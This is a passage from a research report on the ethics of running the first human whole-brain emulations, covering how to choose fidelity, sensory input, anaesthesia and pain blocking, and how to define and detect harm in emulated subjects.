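The real curve might peak elsewhere or not at all. Chomanski reports an argument by Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular hardware, such as how neurons convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. An emulation might then need detail from below the level of the neuron to feel anything, and coarser models would feel nothing however well they behaved. Damage might also reduce distress, since fear requires working circuits. If every fault had that effect, harm would rise steadily with fidelity. But some faults would presumably damage the circuits that restrain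 fear, and researchers would not know beforehand which faults they had. If experience appears abruptly at some fidelity, the worst-off model could be the first one past that point, and small increases in fidelity would give no warning.

### What fading qualia does not cover

Even if experience depends on organisation, Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons does not establish the reassuring conclusion that a crude model, which has lost much of that organisation, has correspondingly fainter experience.

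In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends his principle of organisational invariance, that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. That organisation consists of a set of parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. The description has to be fine enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough.

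The halfway case in Chalmers's replacement story is Joe, who has chips in place of about half his neurons. Joe is rational and attentive, so if his experience were fading, he would be implausibly wrong about it. But this argument requires Joe to be an exact functional copy. Searle had imagined a patient in a similar position who goes blind, wants to cry out, and hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would have to correspond to some process in the brain, and no such process is available because the brain's organisation has not changed. A defective emulation would have a different organisation, so it could contain fears that the donor never had and might be unable to express them. Chalmers notes that if a silicon system fails to duplicate the original organisation, his principle "does not even come into play". He similarly sets aside people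 who are blind but insist that they can see, because "anything goes" in systems with impaired belief formation.

Philosophers dispute the argument even for exact copies. In a companion case, Chalmers imagines a switch that changes someone's experience from red to blue and back without the person noticing, which he considers absurd. Schwitzgebel (2010) replies in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that introspection might well miss a real change. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with no machines being conscious, because the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to realise the required organisation.

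Chalmers accepts that experience fades when function fades with it, as when somebody falls asleep. A poor emulation might be like a drowsy person. But random faults wouldn't reduce function in the coordinated way that falling asleep does, so the emulation might still be able to feel pain after losing speech and reasoning.

### Why lifelike behaviour is weak evidence

A team that judges a model's place on the curve by its behavior can be badly wrong, as two simulated flies from 2026 show.

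The virtual fly in Eon Systems' March video follows taste cues to food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up, and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the fly works. The software passes sensory events to Shiu's model of the fly brain, which runs for 15 milliseconds. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and translates it into commands such as walking forward or turning. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these neurons. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies work out the leg movements. The video also shows activity in the visual system, which the company describes as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

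Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, nevertheless announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a short script could replace the brain model (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) and the video would look much the same. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into steps, and Eon simulated none of them. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from Linssen and Koene's own organisation, the Carboncopies Foundation, makes a similar criticism. It argues that a body with built-in walking routines can turn even random signals into plausible steps, which can hide a brain model's failures. It says modellers should check whether the neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is not performing a task. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. Eon's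 technical account acknowledges most of these limits, and the company is drafting its own framework for specifying fidelity.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a *C. elegans* worm to a simulated fly body, knowing that the model was wrong. Signals from 148 sensors in the body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. A separate neural network then learned to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's joints, with real flies' movements as the target. The hybrid walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has in total. The team trained only the added network, not the worm's connections.

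The reviewers for the journal *eLife* found the evidence for the basic claim solid but had doubts about the details. Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network would do just as well as the worm's wiring, and one reviewer suggested that they test this. Two others wondered whether the worm's circuits were supplying a useful rhythm, since crawling and walking both need one. One of them also asked how the team could have recognised from the results that the model was meaningless if they had not known from the start, and the paper contains no test that would answer this.

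A team with a human emulation would face the same question with more at stake. If they put a trained network between the emulated brain and a simulated mouth, the network might learn to produce calm, fluent sentences from a brain in chaos. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an emulation with faulty motor pathways could be fully aware and do nothing. A sensible control would be to feed the trained network scrambled brain activity. If the calm sentences continued, they would not be evidence of a calm subject. The team would also need to test the brain model itself. Zanichelli and colleagues propose combining behavioural tests with tests of how well the model predicts neural activity and the effects of disturbing it.

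### Setting a minimum before the first human run

Given the likely hump, researchers should escalate run length in human emulations, not fidelity. They should use non-human work to set a minimum fidelity in advance, then lengthen runs in a model that meets it. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026), which concerns simulators outside neuroscience, adapts the principle from older certification practice that a simulator needs only enough fidelity for its stated use. For a first human run, the stated use might be to let a person live in the model for the planned time without injury from its faults. A longer run could need a higher minimum, because errors may accumulate through learning.

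Engineers can settle part of this without running a whole brain. The time step and the number of bits affect only how accurately a computer solves equations the team has already chosen. The team can take an isolated circuit, such as an emulated retina, and shorten the step or add bits until the results stop changing. Linssen and Koene note that variants of this kind are easy to run and compare.

Choosing the right equations is harder. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) distinguishes between how faithfully a simplified model matches a more detailed simulation and how well it reproduces measurements of real brains. A model can match the simulation but not the measurements, because the simulation has its own errors. Researchers therefore need animals whose neural activity they have recorded. The roadmap proposes emulating invertebrates first, then small mammals,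 then large mammals (partly to investigate safety), and finally people. It suggests training an invertebrate before the scan and checking whether the emulation retains what it learned. People who knew an animal should be able to recognise its emulation.

This approach moves some of the harm to animals. Partly working mouse emulations would probably come before fully working ones, and under Sandberg's principle they would be owed the same care as real mice. Very short runs and isolated circuits would reduce the harm but not eliminate it. Animal emulations also cannot reveal faults in language or in the ability to think about one's own life, so a minimum fidelity that is adequate for a pig may be too low for a person.

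Skipping the lower levels is dangerous if the team overestimates its model's fidelity. In the invented example, suppose a team aims for level 5 and has a one in five chance of having built a level 3 model by mistake. The subject's risk is then 0.8 × 4.5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 9.6%. That is about twice the risk at a true level 5, but less than a third of the 30% risk that a team running an escalating trial would knowingly impose at level 3. Better measurement of fidelity would reduce the subject's risk, whereas intermediate human runs would only expose more subjects to the dangerous levels.

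According to the roadmap, early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because nobody will yet know which details are unnecessary. A detailed model is slower, which may conflict with the aim of running in real time. A slow model that is sound still seems safer than a fast one that may not be, although slowness is a disadvantage if suffering is measured by clock time. The first human run should wait until the available computers can run a model of the minimum fidelity at a usable speed.

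## Sensory richness and degree of integration as the dose

After setting a minimum fidelity and planning to increase run length step by step, a team still has to choose what the emulation will see, hear and feel, and how much of the brain to run. The team could start low on both, with a dark, quiet room or a few brain regions, and add more if nothing goes wrong, which might seem kindest. There is some evidence on whether these low settings are gentler, because people have lived in dark, quiet rooms for experiments, and doctors and biologists have kept parts of brains alive in isolation.

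### Volunteers with almost nothing to sense

In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal began paying students $20 a day to lie in bed. *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955) describes how each student lay in a small, constantly lit cubicle, wearing cotton gloves, cardboard cuffs that reached past the fingertips, and a translucent mask that let in light but no shapes. The hum of fans masked outside noise. Students took off the cuffs to eat and use the toilet, and could leave whenever they liked.

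Doane's 13 main subjects agreed to stay for three to six days and lasted about two to five. Nine of them had visual hallucinations, which began after half an hour to 55 hours, with an average of 31 hours. The first were usually spots or lines. For some students, these grew into wallpaper patterns, objects or whole scenes. The students had little control over what they saw. One who was asked to see a bottle of beer saw an empty bottle upside down. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* reported stranger cases from the same laboratory, including a student who felt pellets from a tiny rocket ship hit his arm and two who felt a second body lying beside them. *The pathology of boredom* (Heron, 1957) also reported impaired thinking and childish emotional responses.

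When the masks came off, every student saw the world distorted. Floorboards bent into ridges or hollows, still objects drifted, and things seemed to approach as the student leaned forward. Most of this passed within 20 minutes, though some effects lasted for hours. An escalation trial would have trouble interpreting this pattern, because the disturbance appeared when sensory input increased. A team that started an emulation in a featureless haze and then added a visible room might blame the room for distress the haze had caused.

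Later experiments were larger and better controlled. In *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, a study for the US Army, Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) randomly assigned 176 soldiers to four days alone in a dark, soundproof cubicle and another 176 to ordinary life on the base. More than a third of the isolated men asked to leave early. They reported boredom, losing track of time and unrealistic fears, and some thought that somebody was hiding in the room. They also reported seeing images, but the controls reported equally frequent and vivid ones after only a short spell in the dark, so four days of isolation were not needed to produce them.

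The soldiers also said little, even though staff were listening over an intercom. Many later said they had felt foolish talking to nobody. Sensors under the beds were more informative, because very restless men were likely to ask for release. An emulation's silence would also be weak evidence that it was comfortable.

Volunteers' expectations probably produced some of the early findings. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe left people in a well-lit cubicle for four hours without depriving them of anything. Some had first signed a release form, seen a tray of emergency drugs and received a red panic button, and these people developed many of the effects that psychologists had attributed to deprivation. But expectation may not explain everything. Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes a study in which a quarter of an hour of deprivation increased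 hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood, although these volunteers also had a panic button. The increase was especially marked for perceptual distortions in people already prone to hallucinate. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* (2015) found that anxiety at the time contributed to such experiences but suggestibility did not.

Under other conditions, people enjoy having little to sense. Garland, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST*, assigned 75 people with anxiety and depression to six sessions of either floating in warm salt water in a dark, silent room or resting in a reclining chair. Those allowed to float for up to two hours stayed for 75 minutes on average. No session caused a serious adverse event, and pleasant effects were more common than unpleasant ones. These participants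 had chosen to take part and knew they would soon go home, whereas an emulation that woke in the dark might remember a final illness and not know whether anyone was there.

### Why less input is not a lower dose

*Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments* places isolation, solitary confinement and sensory deprivation on a single spectrum of diminishing richness. If harm increased as richness fell, a trial could use this spectrum as a dose scale and would have to start at the rich end, but the McGill results do not fit that pattern. *Sensory Deprivation*, a psychiatric paper, distinguishes between making stimuli weaker, as a dark room does, making them less patterned, as Doane's translucent mask did, and imposing a structure on them.

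Doane put five persistently hallucinating students in complete darkness to compare it with the mask. Their hallucinations became more vivid for a few minutes, but within two hours they had stopped in three students and greatly diminished in the other two. Two further students spent most of their stay in darkness, and both reported hallucinations almost as soon as Doane gave them the translucent mask. Removing the remaining light seems to have reduced the hallucinations. One possible reason, according to Samson (1966), is that the eye's receptors may fire more by themselves in the dark. Another is that people are more used to darkness than to a uniform glow.

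An emulation could have far less sensory input than a person in a dark room. A living person's retina keeps firing in darkness, and the heart, lungs, joints and skin keep sending signals. Engineers could set all of these to zero. The nearest human evidence, from amputation, is discouraging. Doane cites a survey of 1,576 amputations in which nearly 93% of patients still felt the missing part. One estimate was that as many as three-quarters of these phantoms hurt, though another was much lower. Doane proposed that neurons deprived of their usual input become oversensitive. If so, an emulation with no input would still have considerable neural activity.

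A silent sensory channel can also signal a false emergency. Pressure sensors in the arteries fire faster as blood pressure rises. If engineers left those channels silent, the emulated brainstem would receive the signal that normally means blood pressure has collapsed, and would respond as if to heavy bleeding.

Low sensory richness is therefore not known to be safer, except perhaps for sessions of an hour or so with a willing, well-informed subject. A better first run would use a quiet room the donor knew, with ordinary light and sound and somebody to talk to. The team should keep this setting the same as runs get longer. Deprivation could also make the subject's answers less reliable, because Myers and colleagues found that isolation made people easier to influence. A researcher who asks whether to continue needs an answer the subject would stand by.

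### A body for the emulation

A familiar room is of little use to an emulation without a body to perceive it. Linssen and Lemmens (2016) explain in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* that a brain receives only electrical impulses from the senses, and that the body determines which impulses arrive. They argue that planning and abstract thought are so interwoven with the circuits for sensing and moving that an uploaded person would still need some kind of body, simulated or robotic. They suggest extending the emulation to the point where nerves enter and leave the spine, or as far as the muscles, because scientists understand the signals there much better than those deep in the brain. Software or a robot would supply everything beyond that point. A robot would also require the emulation to run in real time.

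The economist Eli Dourado argues in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy* that emulations would almost certainly go insane whatever engineers did. He says human minds evolved for Stone Age life and already cope badly with offices and processed food, and that for every environmental factor engineers reproduced, there might be thousands they had never considered. His warning about unknown omissions is fair, but he offers no evidence on which ones matter. People can adapt to some very large losses. Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and 47 of the 65 who gave usable answers said they were happy. However, these people could still feel their bodies and had had time to adjust.

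Wrong signals from the body could be worse for an emulation than few signals. Amputees sometimes still feel a ring on a missing finger, which suggests that the brain keeps a detailed expectation of the body it had. Doane mentions a study of 24 children in which no phantom limbs developed after amputations before age six. This weakly suggests that the expectation is learned. If so, an adult donor's emulation would start with an expectation built up over decades, and arms of the wrong length or a numb face would constantly conflict with it.

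Timing errors would also cause conflicts between the senses. Virtual-reality headsets make many people feel sick when the picture lags behind their head movements, and an emulation could not stop the delayed input by taking off a headset. Breathing is a greater worry, because the subject might feel suffocated for the whole run if its simulated blood appeared to contain too much carbon dioxide.

Simplifying the body therefore does not lower the dose. The team should choose one body, matched to the donor's measurements, and test it before the first run. It could start by connecting the body to an emulated spinal cord and checking that the reflexes are normal. This test requires running only part of the nervous system.

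### Running part of a brain

Researchers could reduce integration by computing only some regions, or by computing all of them with some connections cut. A spinal cord or a retina would be a sensible starting point, since few scientists think that either can feel anything alone. With larger parts of the brain, computing less does not reliably lower the dose. Children who lose an entire hemisphere to surgery can grow up to talk, go to school and hold opinions, so running half of a cortex might create one complete subject. Cutting the main connection between the hemispheres might create two. Researchers disagree about whether patients who have had that operation have one stream of consciousness or two.

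Disconnection can also cause distress directly. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, relays signals from the senses, and Doane notes that damage to it can produce exaggerated reactions to ordinary touch and warmth. A partial emulation with a missing or badly connected thalamus might be in pain for this reason.

#### Could an isolated part be conscious?

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether a piece of brain could be conscious with no input from the world or the body and no way to act. They considered brains kept functioning outside the body, surgically disconnected hemispheres, and organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells). Dreams are a reason to take the idea seriously, because a dreamer has vivid experiences while sensing very little and hardly moving. But a dreamer's cortex is still connected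 to the brainstem and thalamus, which help keep it active, whereas an isolated piece of cortex has lost those connections.

A 2019 experiment on pig brains is the nearest thing to a cautious first run. Zvonimir Vrselja, Nenad Sestan and colleagues at Yale took the brains of 32 pigs from a slaughterhouse and, four hours after death, connected them to BrainEx, a system of pumps that circulated a blood substitute for six hours. Small blood vessels reopened, and cells used oxygen and sugar. Neurons in slices cut from the treated brains could still fire, but the team recorded no organised activity across a whole brain.

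According to Science News' *Living brain tissue experiments raise new kinds of ethical questions*, the researchers blocked widespread neural activity in advance and watched for signs of consciousness. If they saw any, their protocol was to stop the activity by giving an anaesthetic and cooling the brain. Karen Rommelfanger, a neuroethicist, told Science News that ethicists had consulted with the team for a couple of years.

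An emulation team could copy most of this by suppressing activity first, monitoring continuously and agreeing beforehand on what would end the run. It would also inherit the experiment's main limitation. The blood substitute contained a drug that dampens neural firing, so we can't tell from the quiet recordings whether organised activity would have returned without it. Similarly, running an emulation with its activity suppressed could show that the software was stable, but not that it was safe to wake the subject.

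#### What disconnected human cortex does

Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes cut all the nerve connections of a diseased hemisphere, or much of one, but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. This operation, called hemispherotomy, stops seizures from spreading, but it also leaves a large piece of living human cortex that can neither sense nor report anything. Blauwblomme and colleagues (2020) scanned two children after the operation and found that regions within the disconnected hemisphere still formed coordinated networks. On its face, this might suggest that the hemisphere still had some kind of experience.

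Colombo and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity from the brains of ten children before the operation and again months or years later. While the children were awake, the isolated cortex produced large, slow waves of fewer than two cycles per second, and its overall pattern of activity resembled that of deep sleep, deep anaesthesia or a vegetative state. The connected hemisphere showed normal waking activity. The result suggests that cortex cut off from the rest of the brain has little or no awareness.

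Slow waves don't prove unconsciousness. People woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, and children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, can have very large slow waves while clearly awake. The hemispheres in the study were also diseased. Slow waves depend partly on ion channels that make whole groups of neurons fall silent together, so an emulation without those channels might leave an isolated cortex active where a biological one would enter a sleep-like state.

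If a team runs parts of a human brain, the evidence favours connecting the brainstem's arousal systems last. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch makes a related proposal to treat an organoid as possibly sentient if it has, or is connected to, a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles.

#### Guidance on organoids

Official guidance on organoids has been more relaxed. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research found no biological evidence that they were conscious or felt pain that would call for specialised review, but asked researchers to stay alert as the tissue became more complex. In 2018, Farahany, Greely and 15 colleagues gave some reasons to think the risk was remote. The largest organoids had two to three million cells and received only primitive sensory input. They also thought consciousness was extremely unlikely in surgically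 removed slices of brain tissue, which have no input or output. These reasons are much weaker for an emulated hemisphere. It would have thousands of times as many neurons as the largest organoid, and its lack of input and output would put it among the cases that Bayne and colleagues worry about.

The recommendations carry over better. Farahany and Greely suggest that a pre-specified level of brain activity could mark the limit of acceptable research, and that someone other than the researchers could act as guardian for a brain model whose welfare was in question. They also warn that signals of consciousness in adults may not mean the same thing in an experimental model.

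Adding regions until the emulation becomes conscious would raise the dilemma McKeown (2023) describes in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*. Researchers cannot learn where suffering begins without risking making something that suffers, but if they never find out, they may cause suffering by accident. McKeown would accept the risk for organoids, including several joined together, because the research could lead to treatments for brain disease. He also notes that such tissue differs greatly from a human person, since it has no body, no speech and nothing like the full range of human experience. A working human emulation would have all three, so his defence does not cover it.

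Organoid researchers worry more about tissue that has senses, because sensory input may make it more likely that the tissue can feel anything at all. But the McGill volunteers suffered from too little input, so a lack of it may be hard on a subject who can already feel. A low dose is probably safe for a retina or a spinal cord. For anything that includes much of the cortex, nobody can say which of two partial brains would be better off.

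### Starting under simulated anaesthesia

A team could instead connect everything and start the whole brain under an anaesthetic. The common anaesthetic propofol makes the brain's main inhibitory signal last longer at its receptors. If the model simulates the resulting currents, engineers could lengthen them by the same amount. In a simpler model, they could strengthen every inhibitory synapse and hope the effect was similar. Farahany and Greely mention anaesthetics as a way to keep animals with transplanted human brain cells in a coma-like state.

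A paused emulation is safer than an anaesthetised one, so anaesthesia is worth using only to test the running system, which is impossible during a pause. If the donor's brain waves were recorded during an operation under propofol, the team could compare the emulation's brain waves with that recording. A poor match would be a reason to stop before waking the emulation.

Even in ordinary patients, anaesthesia does not guarantee unconsciousness. Sanders and colleagues (2017) kept the paralysing drug out of one forearm in 260 patients, and after the breathing tube was in place, 4.6% squeezed a researcher's hand on request. The risk could be higher in an emulation if the team had modelled its receptors badly. Because light anaesthesia can agitate people, being half-awake may also be worse than being asleep or fully awake. Deep anaesthesia is the best-supported low setting among those considered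 here, but harm does not rise steadily as the anaesthesia gets lighter. The team should therefore start with deep anaesthesia, make its checks and then wake the subject smoothly, without holding a run at each level in between.

### Virtual painkillers

In Live Science, Sandberg suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the simulation. In an article that MacSurfer linked to, he said that virtual painkillers could be "way better than real painkillers" because a programmer can omit the pain signals. For a human emulation, the merits of the idea depend on where in the simulation the programmer removes those signals.

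The least intrusive way to block pain is in the simulated nerves, where the software could stop pain signals before they reached the spinal cord and leave the brain unchanged. A few people are born unable to feel pain because of a faulty sodium channel in their nerves, and most have normal intelligence. Their main problem is injury, which matters much less in a body that software can restore. But blocking signals in the nerves would not stop pain that begins in the brain, such as pain after damage to the thalamus and possibly phantom pain. A flawed emulation seems most likely to have these kinds of pain.

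Removing pain circuits from the brain might stop some of that pain, but there is no single pain centre to remove. The areas that respond to pain also contribute to attention, emotion and awareness of the body. Without them, the emulation would no longer match the donor, and a good result would apply only to the altered brain. Deleting a region also might not remove the feeling associated with it. Feinstein and colleagues (2013) studied three people who had lost the amygdala on both sides, a region that scientists had long considered essential for fear. One was famous for showing almost no fear, yet all three panicked when they breathed air rich in carbon dioxide. Even an emulation that felt no pain could still feel terror, grief or shortness of breath.

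Painkillers can also lead a committee to approve too high a dose, because they suppress pain, which is among the first things participants in a drug trial report. In an emulation, unlike in a clinic, the software can record each pain signal as it blocks it. Staff would then see that the simulated left hand was sending signals of a burn even though the subject felt nothing. This works only for pain from the body, because nobody knows how to recognise and intercept all the brain activity that makes up pain.

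On balance, a first run should block pain at the simulated nerves, record what it blocks and leave the brain's own circuits intact. Once awake, the subject could ask to keep or remove the block. If the team later removes it, the subject will be able to feel things that no earlier run has tested, so the next run should be as short as the first.

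## Defining and detecting harm in a running emulation

After each run, the team has to decide whether anything happened to the subject that should count against a longer run. Investigators in drug trials avoid arguing about this afterwards by defining such events before the trial begins.

### How drug trials define a dose-limiting toxicity

A protocol has to define a dose-limiting toxicity precisely enough that two doctors examining the same patient would agree on whether one had occurred. Most cancer protocols start from the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events, the US National Cancer Institute's dictionary of around 800 harms, which describes each harm at each grade of severity. Pain is grade 2 if it makes shopping or managing money difficult, and grade 3 if it stops the patient from washing or dressing.

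The investigators then choose which entries count. A typical list includes fever with a very low white blood cell count and most grade 3 harms outside the blood, but may exempt nausea that medicine controls within a few days. They also set an observation window, because waiting for every possible late harm would delay the second dose indefinitely.

Deciding what caused an event is harder. A patient with liver cancer may develop liver failure because of the drug or because of the tumour. Investigators rate the event's connection to the drug on a scale such as unrelated, unlikely, possible, probable and definite. Many protocols count an event unless something other than the drug clearly explains it. In trials with healthy volunteers the placebo group helps, since headaches that are equally common on placebo probably have another cause.

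### A graded list for emulations

No published scale of this kind appears to exist for emulations, so the one in the following table was made for this report. All times are subjective, and the thresholds are illustrative.

| Event | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Dose-limiting from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Noticeable but easy to ignore | Interrupts a conversation or simple task | Subject can attend to nothing else | Moderate |
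| Panic | Unease that reassurance settles within a minute | Fear that lasts more than five minutes | Terror or a feeling of suffocation, however brief | Moderate |
| Delirium | Unsure of the date or place, but accepts a correction | Repeatedly loses the thread or mistakes who people are | Cannot hold a conversation, or has frightening hallucinations | Moderate |
| Seizure-like activity | Excess synchrony in one region, with no visible effect | Synchrony that spreads or interrupts speech or movement | Synchrony across most of the cortex, or repeated episodes | Mild |
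| Memory loss | A few details that the donor reliably knew | A period of months, or a familiar person | Most of the donor's life, or no new memories forming | Moderate |
| Loss of self | A passing sense of unreality | A lasting sense that the body or thoughts belong to someone else | No sense of being anyone | Moderate |
| Request to stop | Asks whether stopping is possible | Asks to stop, then changes their mind after an explanation | Asks to stop and keeps to it | Moderate |

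This table follows the healthy-volunteer standard and usually counts harms of moderate severity or worse, whereas a cancer protocol would mostly count severe ones. Seizure-like activity counts even when it is mild. The subject may feel nothing, but excess synchrony suggests a fault in the model that learning could make permanent.

Some of these harms may not feel unpleasant. A subject who has lost all memory of a sister may be cheerful, but the loss still counts as harm, just as liver damage that appears only in a blood test counts as harm in a drug trial.

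A request to stop is on the list because it can reveal a harm that nobody thought to include. In drug trials, if a volunteer leaves for personal reasons, investigators usually find a replacement and do not record a toxicity. An emulation has no outside commitments to return to, so a wish to stop is more likely to be about the run itself. The protocol should count the request as evidence against a longer run, however staff are required to respond to it.

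The cancer dictionary has "other" entries for harms that its editors did not foresee. An emulation protocol needs such an entry even more, which could cover any state that the subject or an independent reviewer considers as bad as the moderate entries. The table has no equivalent of grade 4 (life-threatening harm) or grade 5 (death), because it is unclear what either would mean while an intact snapshot exists.

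When run length is the dose, late effects are hard to observe. Doctors can monitor a drug volunteer after a dose without giving more of the drug, but an emulation has no experiences after a run ends, and extending the run to watch it would increase the dose. The team can, however, compare the snapshots from before and after the run without running either. If synapses in a fear circuit had strengthened sharply within ten minutes, that would be a warning about the next hour, even if the subject had noticed nothing.

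### Whether an emulation inherits mental disorder

If the subject panics, the cause could be a fault in the model, a tendency to panic that the donor already had, or the shock of learning that the donor has died and that a computer is now running the donor's mind.

Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that a successful emulation must have the same propensity for mental disorder as the brain it copies. Their premises are that all mental functions are functions of the brain, that the human brain has a propensity for mental disorder, and that a whole brain emulation, by definition, replicates the brain's functions. To support the second premise, they cite surveys in which 21% of adults in the United States had a mental illness in 2020, and 5.6% had a serious one.

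The argument's weak point is that it infers shared propensities from shared functions. A replica of a clock may keep time as the original does without jamming in the same dust. The argument works only if replicating the brain's functions means reproducing what it would do in every circumstance, including those in which it goes wrong. That is a fair reading for disorders that arise from the activity of neurons. If the donor's fear circuits tended to run out of control, a model with the same causal dynamics would have the same tendency.

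Other disorders have causes outside the model. An underactive thyroid can cause depression, infections can cause delirium, and blocked arteries can cause dementia. Krzanowski and Krzanowski accept the project's assumptions that an emulation needs no complete body and can ignore biological detail below some level. Leaving those things out may also remove some causes of disorder. Their premises therefore support the conclusion that an emulation would have some propensity for mental disorder, but not that it would have the same propensity as a human.

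The argument also applies only to complete emulations of individual minds whose donors have no diagnosed disorder. Krzanowski and Krzanowski mention that flaws introduced during building would be a second source of disorder, but do not pursue this. Linssen and Koene cite the argument when they warn of new disorders in cheap emulations, but their warning is about those flaws. For a first human run, the flaws are the larger worry. Surveys that count illness over a whole year are also little help in predicting whether illness will begin within ten minutes.

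The emulation could still inherit problems that appear from the first second of the run if the donor was ill at the end of life. Delirium is common in dying people, and a scan made soon after death might preserve the brain changes that accompanied it. The team should therefore record the donor's psychiatric history and mental state up to death.

A panic attack should count as a dose-limiting event even if the emulation inherited the tendency from its donor, because it is no easier to bear than one caused by a software fault. The cause does affect what the team does next. Engineers can correct a time step that is too long, but if the donor was prone to panic, a more accurate model would panic too. Researchers could also infer less from an inherited disorder about how a second donor's emulation would fare.

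### Asking the subject

The simplest way to find out whether someone is in pain is to ask them to rate it from 0 to 10. Doctors rely on such ratings every day, and an emulation that can talk could also rate its pain.

The emulation's answers might not be honest. A subject who believes that complaints will end the run, and perhaps their existence, has a strong reason to say everything is fine. So does one whose donor spent years hoping the procedure would work. Linssen and Koene note that people taking psychological tests may exaggerate, get defensive or answer carelessly, and that psychologists can design questionnaires to catch inconsistent answers, for instance by comparing two halves of the same test. This would catch a careless subject more easily than one determined to hide a problem.

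Honest answers can also mislead when the questions were written for a different population. Linssen and Koene point out that psychologists only fairly recently began to recommend special techniques for people from cultures that a test's norms don't cover. An emulation would be a more extreme case. Questionnaires about depersonalisation, the feeling of being detached from oneself, ask whether one's surroundings seem unreal, and a healthy subject in a virtual room could truthfully answer yes. The belief that one is dead is normally a symptom of psychosis, but an emulation would be correct to say that its donor is dead.

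Finally, the faults that cause distress may also prevent the subject from reporting it. A subject with damaged language circuits could be in severe pain and say nothing intelligible. If the team is blocking pain at the simulated nerves, a pain rating of 0 will also be weak evidence about the rest of the model.

### Watching what the subject does

Staff could also watch the simulated body for flinching, crying or frantic movement. But this would miss distress in a subject who is aware but cannot move, and there is good medical evidence that some patients are in this state.

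Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres. They gave instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" and looked for a matching brain response with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow, or electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. About a third of the patients had both. Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed the instructions in their heads.

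About half of those 60 showed some signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Bodien and colleagues' percentages imply a rate of roughly one in five among patients diagnosed as being in a coma or a vegetative state. The rate varied from 2% to 45% between centres, partly because they recruited different patients and used different methods. Even so, relying on behaviour clearly misses some people who are aware.

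The brain tests also missed people. Of another 112 patients in the study who could follow commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) did so on a scan or EEG. The tasks require minutes of concentration, and the centres had made their analyses strict to avoid false positives. In the centres' earlier trials, 70% to 100% of healthy volunteers passed. MRI and EEG results agreed hardly more often than chance would predict.

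A team could ask an emulation to imagine playing tennis for several minutes and look for the response in the simulated motor cortex. A clear response would be good evidence that somebody could hear and understand. The lack of one would be much weaker evidence that nobody could, especially if the team feared that the subject was terrified, since few people could keep up the task in a panic.

### Comparing the emulation with its donor

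Before the donor dies, researchers could record the donor's EEG at rest, during sleep, and while the donor watches a frightening film or holds a hand in iced water, a common and harmless way to cause pain. Once the emulation is running, they could calculate what its EEG would look like and see which of the donor's states it most resembles.

The main problem is that the donor's recordings would not include the most important states, such as terror, because no ethics committee would let researchers terrify a dying person for a reference recording. A pattern that matched none of the recordings might therefore be severe distress or a harmless quirk of the model. Uploading itself would probably change a person, so some departures from the donor's old patterns would also be normal.

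An emulation that perfectly matched its donor could still be unwell. If the donor was depressed, a faithful emulation would be depressed too, and a test that looked only for differences would find none. Comparing the two can show that emulation has changed the person, but the team still has to judge whether that person is suffering.

### Reading the simulated brain directly

Researchers can record every simulated neuron, so seizure-like activity should be fairly easy to recognise. Pain and fear are much harder to recognise because, as Linssen and Koene note, scientists cannot yet, in general, read the meaning of a pattern of spikes. Researchers can more easily test whether a brain is in a condition that supports consciousness at all, and the best-validated measure of this is the perturbational complexity index (PCI).

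*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) bases the perturbational complexity index on the idea that the parts of a conscious brain affect one another (integration) and do different things (differentiation). To measure it, researchers hold a magnetic coil against the head and send a brief pulse into the cortex, usually 150 to 200 times. Electrodes on the scalp record the response over the next 300 milliseconds, and averaging the recordings removes most activity unrelated to the pulse.

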